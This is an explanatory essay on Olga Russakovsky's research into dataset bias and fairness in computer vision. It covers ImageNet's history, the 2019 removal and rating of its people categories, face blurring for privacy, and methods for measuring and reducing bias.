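# Olga Russakovsky on dataset bias, fairness in computer vision and responsible AI

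## Russakovsky's work and the early case for fairness, 2016 to 2018

Olga Russakovsky is a computer scientist at Princeton University who works on computer vision, the branch of AI that gets computers to recognise and describe what is in images and video. She helped lead the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in which research teams compared their image-recognition programs, and she co-founded AI4ALL, a US nonprofit that teaches AI to young people from groups underrepresented in the field. Since 2018 she has also spoken publicly about fairness in computer vision, focusing on programs that work worse for some people than for others or that repeat stereotypes, often because of the pictures they learned from.

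According to Russakovsky's curriculum vitae (2024), she graduated in mathematics from Stanford in 2007, joined Fei-Fei Li's vision lab there in 2010 and finished a doctorate under Li in 2015, with a thesis on recognising objects at large scale. After two years at Carnegie Mellon she moved to Princeton in 2017, where she is now an associate professor and associate director of the university's AI laboratory. She became chair of AI4ALL's board in February 2024.

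### ImageNet and the ImageNet challenge

Russakovsky worked on the contest that grew out of ImageNet, a dataset of labelled photographs. Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and four co-authors presented the dataset in 2009, the year before Russakovsky joined Li's lab. Journalists often describe her as a creator of ImageNet, which doesn't fit these dates. Computer Vision News (2021) called her "one of the original creators", and Downey (2023), in *Olga Russakovsky*, a profile for Princeton, put her on the team that came together "to launch ImageNet".

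ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the meanings in a hierarchy, so that a working dog is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of canine. For each category, the builders gathered candidate photographs from the internet and had people check that each one matched. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) reported in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014.

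The challenge used a small part of this, with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. Teams trained a program on those images, then ran it on new photographs whose labels the organisers kept back. The program could name five categories for each photograph and succeeded if one of them was right. Its score was the share of test photographs it got wrong.

ImageNet (2010) lists Alex Berg, Deng and Li as the organisers of the first contest. Russakovsky is not among the organisers listed in ImageNet (2011) and ImageNet (2012) for the next two rounds. In the 2012 round, a deep neural network won by a wide margin and turned the field towards deep learning. ImageNet (2013) lists Russakovsky first. She may well have helped earlier, since she was in the lab, but the public record first shows her leading the contest in 2013. The contest ran until 2017, and she and Deng share first authorship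 of the paper that documents it.

The 2013 round also added a harder task, in which a program had to find every instance of 200 kinds of object in a picture. Labelling the 40,152 test images alone by asking a person about each category in each image would have taken some eight million questions. Russakovsky, Deng and Li worked out a shortcut, which McIntosh (2018) illustrates in *Making Smart Machines Fair*, a profile for the Princeton Alumni Weekly. Instead of asking separately about chairs, desks, tables and hat racks, the system asks whether there is any furniture and moves on if the answer is no. AI4ALL (2017) described Russakovsky's labelling method as "crucial in the creation of ImageNet", but going by the challenge paper, the hierarchical questions belong to the 2013 detection task, four years after the dataset first appeared.

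### How a model learns from pictures, and how bias gets in

A model learns to recognise a strawberry from labelled photographs, without anyone writing a rule for what one looks like. It starts with a very large set of adjustable numbers, which it uses to score each possible label for a photograph. A training procedure compares those scores with the label a person gave and adjusts the numbers slightly so that the right label would score higher next time. After many rounds of this over a million images, the model can often label photographs that were not in the training set. It learns whatever went along with the label in the training pictures, which may be the shape and colour of the fruit but may also be the bowl holding it.

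Dataset bias is a systematic difference between what a dataset shows and the world or population in which people use the resulting model. Computer vision researchers knew about the general problem well before anyone connected it to social groups. Russakovsky and her co-authors devote one sentence to the need to examine the bias in any standard dataset, citing a 2011 paper by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros.

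One problem is uneven representation, where a dataset contains many more examples of some groups or places than others. The usual example is MIT's 2018 Gender Shades study, which tested commercial face-analysis programs from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii. Downey reports error rates of 21 to 35 percent for darker-skinned women and under 1 percent for lighter-skinned men, and attributes the gap to training sets with far more white men than Black women. That explanation is likely, though the study tested the finished products and not their training data.

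An average score can hide a gap like this. Suppose a group makes up 2 percent of the test images, and a program gets half of those wrong but only 5 percent of the rest. Its overall error is 5.9 percent, and a team that looked only at that figure would think the program was good.

Portrayal concerns what a group is shown doing, with whom and where, regardless of how many pictures it appears in. McIntosh mentions a widely used image collection in which shopping and washing were associated with women, and coaching and shooting with men. Models trained on it learned the same associations. Adding more photographs of women shopping would even out the count but strengthen the association.

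A model can also make a link from its training data stronger in its own predictions, which researchers call bias amplification. For example, if women appear in 70 percent of the cooking pictures in a training set (an invented figure), a model will be right most often on unclear pictures of cooks if it always predicts "woman." It may then predict women in 80 or 90 percent of cooking scenes.

### From "AI's Research Rut" to the talks of 2018

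Russakovsky's first widely available argument on fairness in AI was *AI's Research Rut*, a short opinion piece that MIT Technology Review published in August 2016. She complained that people picture AI as one kind of thing, such as a humanoid robot, a self-driving car or deep learning, so students get excited about only those few things. If their role models are also all alike, she argued, the students who stay are the ones who "fit in", and the field keeps producing the same style of researcher. Her remedy was to bring in people with a wider range of experience. She argued that a team working on hunger relief would benefit from researchers who know poor countries at first hand, and a team building assistive devices from researchers with physical disabilities. Her argument concerned which problems get attention and who understands them, and the piece never mentions biased data.

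She had already acted on it in 2015, when she and Li started a two-week summer camp at Stanford to teach AI to high-school girls. She was motivated partly by her own experience as the only woman among the doctoral students in her first Stanford lab, and told McIntosh that she nearly left computer science before she moved to Li's lab. The camp grew into AI4ALL, which Russakovsky dates to 2017 on her home page, although her curriculum vitae lists her on its board from 2016. By the summer of 2018, six universities hosted camps. According to Nathans (2018), in *Bringing a broader vision to artificial intelligence*, most of the students at the first Princeton camp were girls and most were not white. The organisation has since reached thousands of students, according to Princeton Engineering's *Diversifying AI through data collection and career development* (2024), and now also runs a programme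 for undergraduates.

Fairness first appears in the titles of Russakovsky's talks in May 2018. Up to the spring of 2015 she had lectured mainly on the ImageNet challenge and large-scale recognition. Her usual title was "Scaling Up Object Detection" from June 2015 to January 2016, and "The Human Side of Computer Vision" from February 2016 to February 2018. On 2 May 2018 she gave two talks at the O'Reilly AI conference, a trade event in New York. The first was *AI4ALL* (2018), a fifteen-minute keynote subtitled "AI will change the world, but who will change AI?" The subtitle was similar to the slogan on the camp's website, which was quoted that month in Nextgov's *The Future of AI Depends on High-School Girls* (2018), a reprint from The Atlantic. Two hours later she gave a longer technical session, *Fairness and bias in computer vision* (2018), which her curriculum vitae lists as "Five reasons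 why fairness is important and relevant in computer vision". In June she spoke on fairness at two workshops at CVPR, the main computer vision conference.

So the same audience heard about who builds AI and what is wrong with the data on the same morning. McIntosh's profile, published three weeks later, connects the two issues and contains two claims worth examining closely.

### Is bias easier to find in a machine?

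The journalist McIntosh paraphrases Russakovsky as confident that people can measure bias in machines and reduce it enough to make them fairer than humans. In her quoted remarks, which are about humans, Russakovsky says it is "very difficult to reveal bias in humans", hard to convince them that they have it, and extremely difficult to undo what years of culture have done.

This seems right about finding bias. For *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell’Acqua and colleagues had about 400 machine-learning engineers each write a program to predict people's mathematics scores from the kind of information in a job application. They then gave the programs pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender and compared the predictions. This test is easy to run on a program, and they could repeat it across millions of predictions, whereas a human recruiter who sees the same application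 twice with one word changed will notice. A person still has to think of varying gender, though.

Correcting the bias was harder. Some of the engineers received a plain-language paper on how to adjust for unrepresentative data. Those who understood and applied it reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only a reminder that bias exists. Machines may be easier to change than people, but someone still has to make the changes. Five years later, Russakovsky sounded more modest, telling Downey that "you can't build an unbiased system" but that you can do better than the field does now.

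### Do diverse teams build less biased AI?

"Forget political correctness," Russakovsky told McIntosh, "diversity brings better outcomes." In McIntosh's paraphrase, she regards every success by an AI4ALL graduate as proof that diverse teams can build more reliable AI on less biased data. Li made a related argument to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), saying that "we want the creators of this technology to reflect who we are". Her argument is partly about who ought to hold power over a technology, and one can accept it without evidence about error rates. Russakovsky's claim does need such evidence, because it predicts better results.

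The profile gives one figure. After the first Stanford camp, about 90 percent of the campers said they felt they had a mentor or role model in computer science. This is a good result for a camp, and it bears directly on the worry in the 2016 piece about students who see nobody like themselves. But it measures the camp's effect on the girls and doesn't compare AI systems built by more and less diverse teams. The successes of graduates don't prove much either, since nobody knows what a less diverse team would have built in their place. The best-known anecdote in the profile has the same limitation. In 2015, Google's photo application labelled a selfie of a Black couple as "gorillas", and some experts thought a more inclusive team would probably have caught the problem. They may be right, but this is a guess about a team that did not exist.

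The experiment by Cowgill and colleagues is again the closest thing to a direct test. Besides varying the advice, they gave some engineers representative training data and others a skewed sample. They also recorded the engineers' gender, race and scores on a test of implicit bias. The skewed data caused most of the bias in the predictions. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low implicit-bias scores wrote less biased code.

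They did find an advantage for mixed teams, though it had little to do with sensitivity to injustice. Engineers of the same gender, especially men, tended to make the same mistakes. Averaging a man's and a woman's predictions therefore cancelled out more errors than averaging two men's, and gave better predictions. This is an improvement in accuracy, which is a narrower finding than the predictions being "less biased".

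I do not think the null result refutes Russakovsky's argument. Only about 5 percent of the engineers were Black or Latino, so a difference for those groups would be hard to detect. Each engineer also worked alone on a task and dataset the researchers supplied, while Russakovsky's argument is largely about the choices made before that point. "Our own human bias informs what questions we ask about AI," she told McIntosh. If diverse teams help by asking for different data, or by noticing who is missing from it, this experiment could not have shown that benefit.

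*The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) covers that earlier stage through interviews with 25 practitioners on four AI projects at a software company operating in Brazil and Portugal. One described revising a dataset to include people with vitiligo and other visible skin conditions that standard models had failed to represent. Another said that having a deaf colleague on the project "completely changed the way we worked". These are examples of the mechanism Russakovsky has in mind, but they are people's accounts of their own teams, and the study did not measure the resulting systems. The participants were not anonymous, and none of them reported any friction, which other studies of diverse teams do find. The researchers suspect that some participants gave the answers that sounded right.

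The people who label the data also affect the model, but it is unclear whether changing who they are makes it fairer. In *Whose Preferences?* (2024), researchers trained separate models on fairness judgements from annotators of different gender, race and age. The models differed by more than chance would explain, but in no clear direction.

This evidence makes it plausible that diversity improves the choice of problems and data, and gives some support to the claim that it improves accuracy. It does not yet support the idea that engineers from under-represented groups write less biased code when the data are the same. Most of the evidence postdates 2018, so Russakovsky could not have cited it at the time. McIntosh reports that she and her Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan regarded a diverse workforce as helpful but not sufficient. Narayanan had helped to show in 2017 that programs trained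 on ordinary text absorb its stereotypes. In February 2018 the two won a grant from Princeton's engineering school to find and correct bias in computer vision, starting by measuring it in the standard datasets that most researchers used. These included ImageNet, whose best-known critics did not emerge until 2019.

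## ImageNet's categories of people: the criticism and the repair

The full ImageNet has 2,832 categories of people, which contain about one in twelve of its pictures. Some are ordinary, such as skier and nurse. Others are insults and slurs, and many name traits that nobody could see in a photograph, such as philanthropist. The ImageNet challenge used only three of the categories (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player) and researchers rarely trained programs on the rest, so the people categories drew little attention for ten years. That changed in September 2019, when a scholar and an artist publicised a website that applied the labels to visitors' faces.

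### How insults became labels

The insults came from WordNet, which psychologists and linguists at Princeton began compiling in 1985. ImageNet's builders knew that insults, though reasonable to include in a dictionary, should not be labels for photographs of real people, so in 2009 they dropped every entry marked in its definition as offensive, derogatory, pejorative or a slur. Yang, Qinami and colleagues reviewed the list a decade later for *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) and found that many offensive entries had stayed in because they had no such warning. Russakovsky is the last of the paper's five authors, who also include Deng and Li.

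ImageNet's builders collected pictures by querying several search engines in several languages. Search engines at the time relied mostly on captions and tags, and only about a tenth of their results were correct. The engines also tended to return the most distinctive pictures. The category for Bahamians, for example, filled up with people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions.

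Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, checked the pictures. They saw a category's name and definition with a set of candidate pictures, and clicked on the ones that matched. They were not asked whether a photograph could show the trait at all. Harder categories needed agreement from more workers, which should have kept categories that can't be seen in a photograph empty, but there were more than 160 million candidates, so a few pictures got through for almost any word. Workers also lean towards accepting pictures. Kaiyu Yang, the graduate student who led the repair, said in Sharlach (2020), *Researchers devise approach to reduce biases in computer vision data sets*, that people "feel pressured to select some images" and tend to pick the stereotypical ones.

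### "Excavating AI" and ImageNet Roulette

Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, and the artist Trevor Paglen described the results in *Excavating AI*, an essay dated 19 September 2019. They found a child in sunglasses under "failure, loser" and a woman asleep on a plane under "snob". There were categories for debtors and kleptomaniacs, and separate ones for assistant and associate professors, although academic rank isn't visible in a person's face.

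Crawford and Paglen's website, ImageNet Roulette, ran a model trained only on the people categories. When a visitor uploaded a photograph, the program detected any faces and the model gave each one a label, often an offensive one. Paglen, in *ImageNet Roulette*, calls the project "a provocation". It works as one, but it shows what a model would do if trained on these labels, and hardly anyone had trained one that way. Crawford and Paglen acknowledge that people typically used ImageNet to recognise objects. Still, the labels had been online for a decade, and anyone could have built the same program for serious use.

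The essay's main argument is that a category such as "debtor" in an image dataset presupposes that debt shows in a person's appearance. Crawford and Paglen compare this to physiognomy, the old pseudoscience of reading character from faces. Deleting the insults leaves that assumption in place, so they say there is "no easy technical 'fix'", whether by changing the demographics, deleting offensive terms or evening out skin tones. The argument is convincing for debtors and snobs, but much weaker for trumpeters, whom viewers can usually identify by their instrument. For categories like that, their case rests on which people the search engines returned and on the use of their pictures without asking them.

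### Which came first

The evidence suggests that the repair began before the public criticism, as the team says. In a post on the ImageNet website dated 17 September 2019, Yang and colleagues wrote that they had been working on it for the past year, had disabled downloads of the full dataset in January and had submitted a paper in August. The exact starting date, 1 September 2018, comes from a later revision of the post's introduction. The paper gives autumn 2018, which is consistent with the grant Russakovsky and Narayanan had won in February 2018.

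Those dates come from the team itself, but its critics confirm the most important one. Crawford and Paglen noticed that the pictures of people disappeared from ImageNet's site in January 2019, eight months before their essay, so the team was not merely reacting to ImageNet Roulette.

In January the site displayed only a maintenance notice, and the public explanation came much later. The team's post appeared five days after Crawford and Paglen's exhibition opened in Milan and two days before their essay, so the publicity may well have affected its timing. Crawford and Paglen had been studying training datasets for two years, and they thank both Russakovsky and Narayanan for feedback and conversations. The team insists that it "initiated, conceptualized, and executed" the research alone. That may be true of the work, but each side could still have learned from the other.

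### Removing, rating and balancing

The repair had three steps. In the first, twelve graduate students at Princeton marked each people category as offensive, sensitive or safe. Slurs and profanity counted as offensive. Sensitive labels were those that could hurt someone if misapplied, including any label for religion, nationality or sexual orientation. The students' instructions were to mark a label as unsafe if they could think of any reason against it, so "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist" were marked unsafe along with the slurs. In total, the students marked 1,593 categories as unsafe, and the team planned to delete these with their 600,040 pictures.

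The second step dealt with labels for traits that are not visible. Mechanical Turk workers rated how easily each remaining label brought a picture to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The team averaged about nine ratings per label and set the threshold at 4. Rock star passed with 4.86, while bookworm failed with 3.77 and hobbyist with 1.20. The team planned to flag the labels that failed rather than delete them, and advised researchers not to train on them.

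| Stage of the repair | People categories left | Pictures in them |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| After removing unsafe labels | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| After setting aside labels rated below 4 | 158 | 133,697 |

The paper's counts are safer to use than the others in circulation. Crawford and Paglen give 2,833 categories, probably because they counted "person" itself, and Sharlach's 2,932 looks like a misprint. Russakovsky mentioned 2,200 to The New York Times in November 2019, which matches none of the team's figures. She may have been loosely recalling the nearest one, 2,394, which is the number of labels that workers had rated by the time of the September post. That figure leaves out the 438 offensive labels from the original 2,832 but includes the 1,155 sensitive ones.

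The team points out that the rating is flawed because it measures how easily a word calls up a mental image, not whether a stranger could check the label against a photograph. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0, although nothing in a picture distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman. Unfamiliar words scored low whatever they meant. "Cotter", a word for a Scottish peasant, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36.

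Another experiment supports the critics, though it wasn't designed to. Yang and colleagues trained a standard neural network to distinguish 143 of the safe categories. It was right 63.8 percent of the time on labels that had passed the rating and 53.0 percent on those that had failed, a fairly small gap. It reached 89 percent on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, because workers had approved pictures of ancient artefacts for that category, and artefacts are easy to tell from people. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a label describes anything visible about a person. A network could score just as well on "debtor" if the pictures of debtors happened to look alike.

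In the third step, workers recorded the apparent gender, skin colour and age of the people in 13,900 images, 100 from each of the 139 remaining categories that had enough. On average, 6.2 percent of a category's pictures showed someone with dark skin, but the share was 66.4 percent for rappers and 51.9 percent for first ladies, where most of the pictures were of Michelle Obama.

The team then designed a web tool that would balance a category by leaving pictures out. Suppose a category holds 1,000 pictures of programmers, 900 of men and 100 of women, which is roughly the split Sharlach reports. If a researcher asks for equal numbers, the tool first drops ten of the pictures of women at random, so that nobody can work out the recorded gender of a missing picture. It then matches the remaining 90 with 90 pictures of men, which gives the researcher 180 of the original 1,000 pictures.

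The tool balances only one attribute at a time, because asking for equal numbers by both gender and skin colour would leave very few pictures. Even a balanced set can show women programmers differently from men, since the tool changes how many pictures of each group appear but not how they are portrayed. The team decided not to publish the records for individual pictures because a wrong guess about someone's gender or age could distress that person. This prevents other researchers from using those records to measure whether a model makes more mistakes on one group than another.

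The tool's user decides what the right balance is. One user might want half the programmers to be women, and another might want about 20 percent, the US figure that Sharlach gives. Yang told Sharlach that the team did not want to specify a correct balance, since populations differ from country to country. This is reasonable for a general-purpose dataset, but it leaves the political choice that Crawford and Paglen worried about to whoever downloads the pictures.

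### Prabhu, Birhane and the people in the background

The repair didn't change the challenge set, the most heavily used part of ImageNet, because its three people categories passed both tests. But many of the set's pictures in other categories also show people, such as someone sitting in a barber's chair or walking a husky.

Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane made these people central to their criticism in *Large image datasets* (2020), asking in the subtitle whether such datasets were "a pyrrhic win for computer vision". They used the challenge pictures to demonstrate how to audit a dataset with measurements, and argued that ImageNet still deserved scrutiny after a decade because so many later datasets had copied its methods. Birhane answers the subtitle's question in her thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), where she writes that the field's success harmed minoritised groups and eroded privacy,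 consent and people's control over their own images.

Prabhu and Birhane's audit had its clearest effect on Tiny Images, an MIT dataset of 80 million pictures in more than 50,000 categories that, like ImageNet, took its labels from WordNet. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) describes how they found slurs among the labels and, on closer inspection, pornographic pictures taken without consent. MIT withdrew the whole dataset because it was too large, and its 32-pixel images too small, for people to check by eye. ImageNet's builders had a similar problem with labels but chose to repair their dataset.

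*A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (March 2021) dealt with the people in the background of the pictures. Yang, Yau and colleagues ran Amazon's face detector over all 1,431,093 challenge pictures, then paid workers to correct the results. They added the human checks partly because face detectors can work worse for some groups, whose faces would then have stayed visible more often. They found 562,626 faces, spread across 17 percent of the pictures. In categories such as volleyball and military uniform, more than 90 percent of the pictures had at least one face.

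They made one copy of the dataset with the faces blurred and another with grey boxes over them, and trained a range of standard networks on each. Accuracy on the challenge's five-guess measure fell by an average of 0.4 percentage points with blurring and 0.7 with boxes. When adapted to four other tasks, including one about faces, networks trained on the altered pictures did about as well as those trained on the originals.

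The average loss is small, but some categories lose much more. VentureBeat's *ImageNet creators find blurring faces for privacy has a minimal impact* reports drops of 13 to 60 percent depending on the category, and mentions harmonicas and masks, which sit close to the face. Programs also got worse at telling apart two breeds of sled dog, although few of those pictures contain human faces. For most uses, blurring still protects privacy with little loss of accuracy, which undermines the idea that object recognition requires images showing strangers' faces.

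Yang and colleagues say that blurring does not guarantee protection, since a person or a program may still recognise someone from height or clothing. They worry that their own work could create a false impression of safety.

Prabhu and Birhane objected for a different reason. Their paper had suggested blurring faces, and the ImageNet team's new paper did not cite them. According to VentureBeat, they wrote that they had tried several times to reach the team, and accused it of "tactical abdication of responsibility" and of erasing critical work. Russakovsky told Wired that an updated version would cite them, and the version published in 2022 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, credits them with raising ImageNet's privacy problems and suggesting this remedy. The team appears to have had the idea first, since an update to its website on 13 October 2019, eight months before Prabhu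 and Birhane's paper, already lists blurring faces among its projects. But they were right that the citation was missing, and the team added it only after they complained publicly.

### What dataset builders owe, and to whom

Russakovsky told Sharlach that researchers with technical expertise need to join these discussions, and that the paper's core message was "around constructive solutions". She took as given "the reality that we need to collect the data at scale" with paid online workers, and asked how to do that more fairly. Her main disagreement with the critics is over that premise. Prabhu and Birhane question whether the field should collect pictures of people this way at all, and Crawford and Paglen object to using people's holiday photographs without their knowledge.

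If one accepts her starting point, the builders should check the labels for offence, drop those that no picture can support, find out who is in the pictures, and let the public report what they missed. *Fairness in visual recognition*, a set of slides from August 2020 by Russakovsky, Ramaswamy and colleagues, calls for work to increase representation, to examine and understand the data, and to "constructively engage with the issues". The 2019 paper assigns a share of the responsibility to every stage of building a system, because someone can use even an accurate dataset and model with malicious intent.

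Most of these duties protect the people to whom a model is later applied. The people in the photographs got less attention at first. The 2019 paper treated their privacy as outside its scope, apart from its decision to withhold the demographic records. The 2020 slides list the privacy of subjects, especially minors, and the consent of those who made the pictures, with the note "working on this". In December 2021, Russakovsky and Kaiyu Yang spoke on "Fairness and privacy aspects of ImageNet" at NeurIPS, another major machine-learning conference, four days after she had spoken there on "responsible data collection".

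Blurring faces is the team's main privacy measure, but it doesn't address consent. Nobody asked the people in the pictures for permission in 2009, twelve years before the team blurred their faces. Contacting hundreds of thousands of strangers found through search engines is hardly feasible, so a dataset builder who takes consent seriously would have to leave people out or start again with volunteers. Leaving people out is possible for some purposes, and Yang and colleagues mention a dataset by Yuki Asano and others that does so. Such a dataset would be no use for teaching a program to recognise what people are doing.

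Old copies are a harder problem still. Researchers had downloaded ImageNet many times before 2019, and Crawford and Paglen found that the web addresses of the original pictures were still available after the pictures had disappeared from the site. The team cannot recall the copies or the addresses. It did publish identification numbers for the unsafe categories, so anyone with an old copy can delete them, but doing so is voluntary. Crawford and Paglen also see a drawback in deletion, because researchers who cannot inspect a dataset cannot trace its faults in the systems built on it. A restricted archive for auditors might meet both concerns, and they leave the design of something like it to future work.

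The team conceded in its post that a "safe" label is only one that is not offensive, and that inferring it from a picture may still be impossible, useless or wrong. The team defends some uses, such as spotting swimmers so that a lifeguard system can watch them, and wants people to judge each application separately. In the paper, it also considers changing "basketball player" to "person interacting with a basketball", which describes what is in the picture rather than who someone is. That would address much of the complaint about physiognomy. Crawford and Paglen, quoted by The Art Newspaper (2019), doubted that "technical de-biasing" would resolve the deeper issues but applauded the team for "taking the first step".

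The ImageNet team closed downloads of the full dataset in January 2019 but kept the 1,000 challenge categories available, free for academic use on request. It released the blurred version of those categories in March 2021 and told VentureBeat that it planned to withdraw the unblurred one. As of August 2026, Yang and colleagues' project page links to the paper and the 2019 post, but not to a working version of the promised balancing tool.

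## Where bias comes from and what technical fixes leave undone

The New York Times interviewed Russakovsky and other researchers for *Dealing with Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, which her curriculum vitae dates to 19 November 2019. She named three sources of bias. The first is the data, which may contain too few people from some groups, or enough of them but in stereotyped roles. Women programmers, for instance, often appear beside a man or with one looking over their shoulder. The second is the algorithms, which can strengthen a bias already in the data. The third is the people who build AI, a fairly uniform group who find it hard to think broadly about the world's problems. She did not think anyone could build an unbiased AI system, but she thought the field could build a much better one.

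Timnit Gebru, a co-author of Gender Shades who worked at Google at the time, gave a different kind of answer in the same article. She complained that when people talk about bias, they often mean making a system perform equally well for every group. She thought they should first ask whether the task should exist, who creates and controls the system, and who it will be used on. If a program that claimed to judge job applicants' honesty from their faces rejected more women than men, Russakovsky's three causes would help explain the difference. Gebru would ask why an employer should have such a program at all, a question that equal error rates would not answer.

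A month later, Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) divided AI's reformers into "bias-fixers", who think more mathematics can remove prejudice from the systems, and "bias-blockers", who want AI kept out of some high-stakes decisions. Russakovsky fits the first group only partly. Most of her research is on fixes, but she had just told a national newspaper that no fix would be complete.

Over the next fourteen months, her talks presented the causes of bias as a chain. In slides from August 2020, Russakovsky and colleagues drew human history and prejudice leading to large-scale data, then to AI models, and then to decisions made with AI. Beside the chain is the question "Can we adjust the AI design to mitigate these effects?" The chain widens the human cause from the people who build AI to the whole society that produced the pictures. The talk returns to the builders at the end, with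 AI4ALL and the question of who will change AI.

### Equal numbers, unequal pictures

An invented example shows how the first two causes combine. Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs of people at computers, 500 of men and 500 of women. Of the men, 400 are typing and 100 are watching someone else type. Of the women, 200 are typing and 300 are watching. Men and women are equally represented but portrayed very differently.

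A model now has to label each person in a similar set of 1,000 pictures as typing or watching. In half of the pictures the hands are visible, and the model is always right. In the other half the hands are hidden, so the model guesses the activity that was more common for that person's gender in training, which was typing for men and watching for women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Actually typing | 400 | 200 |
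| Labelled as typing | 450 | 100 |
| Actually watching | 100 | 300 |
| Labelled as watching | 50 | 400 |

The model mislabels half of the women who were typing as onlookers, but none of the men who were typing. Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, use a standard measure of bias amplification that fits this case. The measure is the share of men among the people the model labels as typing (450 of 550, or 82 percent) minus their share among the people who really are typing (400 of 600, or 67 percent). By this measure, the model has amplified the bias by about 15 percentage points.

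Balancing the dataset by gender would not help, because it is already balanced. The stereotype also makes the model more accurate. It labels 85 percent of the pictures correctly, whereas a model that ignored gender and guessed "typing" whenever the hands were hidden would get 80 percent. This is one form of the "delicate tradeoff between accuracy and fairness" mentioned in the slides, but it depends on the test data. In an office where women and men both typed 60 percent of the time, for example, the stereotyping model would drop to 75 percent, while the other would stay at 80.

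The measure can also combine two effects in a single figure. A model may use a person's gender to guess the activity, as here, or use the activity to guess the gender. The 2024 survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* includes a 2021 paper by Angelina Wang and Russakovsky on "directional" bias amplification that measures the two effects separately.

### Auditing a dataset with REVISE

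People can't correct the unequal portrayal until they notice it, and nobody can look through millions of pictures by hand. *REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a free program that automates part of the search. It computes statistics about the objects, people and places in a set of images, using whatever labels the images have. It then lists unusual patterns, so users don't need to know in advance which bias to look for.

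In COCO, a widely used collection of images of everyday scenes, people labelled male filled 27 percent of the picture on average, compared with 14 percent for people labelled female. People with darker skin tended to appear smaller and further from the centre. When a person was too small to identify or a face detector found no face, annotators who had assigned a gender chose male 77 percent of the time, which makes the gender labels suspect too.

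Counting objects misses the kind of difference in the computer example, so REVISE also estimates whether a person is using an object. It divides the distance between the centres of the person and the object by the square root of the product of their areas, because things far from the camera look smaller and closer together. In OpenImages, a collection of Flickr photographs, men and women appeared with organs about equally often, but the men were more often playing them.

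The distance between a person and an object is a rough guide to whether the person is using it. The team checked this by hand on six kinds of object and found that distance predicted use with 67 percent accuracy for balls and tables and 88 percent for guitars, where guessing would give 50 percent. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy, because the team chose each cut-off on the same pictures it used for the check. The measure is good enough to suggest where someone should look, which is how the team uses it.

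Some of the patterns are harmless. REVISE reports that safari pictures are underrepresented in the United States, as one would expect. It also estimates that visitors took most of the photographs for about 47 percent of the countries in one large Flickr collection. The team found no notable difference between the visitors' pictures and the locals', even though visitors might be expected to take more stereotypical ones.

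Russakovsky and colleagues therefore present REVISE as an aid in both the August 2020 slides and a later version from January 2021, and add that "fairness ultimately requires manual intervention". The program can report that most of the organists are men. Whether to collect more pictures of women playing the organ depends on whether the dataset should show the world as it is or as its builders would like it to be, and on how people will use the model. Wang and colleagues say that nobody can automate this judgement. They also admit that their analysis sorts people into two genders and uses skin tone as a stand-in for race, which can harm people who do not fit the categories.

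### Changing how the model learns

Collecting more pictures may not remove a skew in the data that reflects a real difference in the world, so researchers have also tried to train models that ignore it. In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (CVPR 2020), Zeyu Wang, Klint Qinami, Russakovsky and four others compared the main methods.

They began with a case that has nothing to do with people, so that they could control the bias exactly. They took 50,000 tiny pictures of ten kinds of object and turned 95 percent of them grey in five categories, but only 5 percent in the other five. They then tested the model on pictures where colour gave no clue to the category.

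An ordinary network got 89.0 percent of the colour test pictures right, while a network trained only on grey pictures got 93.0 percent. The ordinary network did worse, despite having more information to learn from, because it had learned to link colour with five of the categories and kept choosing them.

The researchers tried several remedies. Oversampling shows the network the rare combinations more often. Adversarial training adds a second program that predicts the group (here, colour or grey) from the network's internal features, and penalises the network when the prediction is correct. The team's own method, domain-independent training, uses one shared network with a separate final classifier for each group. Each picture trains only its own group's classifier. At test time, the program adds the two classifiers' scores for each category and picks the category with the highest total.

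They also tested the methods on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, by recognising 34 attributes such as smiling. Each attribute was more common in pictures of one gender. The score for faces in the table below is average precision, weighted so that men and women count equally. Negative amplification means the predictions were less skewed than the data.

| Training method | Objects: accuracy (%) | Faces: score (%) | Faces: bias amplification |
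|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5 | 74.7 | 0.010 |
| Oversampling | 89.1 | 77.6 | −0.061 |
| Adversarial | about 84 | 71.9 | 0.019 |
| Domain-independent | 92.0 | 76.3 | −0.035 |

The researchers write in the paper's abstract that domain-independent training "outperforms all other methods". That is true for the objects, but plain oversampling did better on the faces, as they acknowledge near the end. They had expected this, because oversampling works when the groups look similar and there are plenty of pictures. When they replaced the grey pictures with ones from ImageNet, oversampling did slightly worse than ordinary training, because the network memorised the few rare examples. The best method therefore depends on the data, and a team has to test several.

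The result for adversarial training was the more useful one, since other researchers had often recommended it. According to the slides, a picture carries so many clues to the group that a network can hardly avoid learning them. After adversarial training, a simple classifier could still tell colour from grey 78 percent of the time. Removing a clue can also remove something the task needs. For example, a bank's loan model needs the applicant's job, but the word "nurse" is also a clue to gender, which the model must not use. One slide is headed "Adversarial de-biasing does not work", which is a stronger claim than tests on a few datasets can support. The summary in the August 2020 talk, "not nearly as effective as claimed", is closer to the evidence. The same talk included a warning about papers that report equal error rates without overall accuracy, since a method can equalise error rates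 by performing badly for every group.

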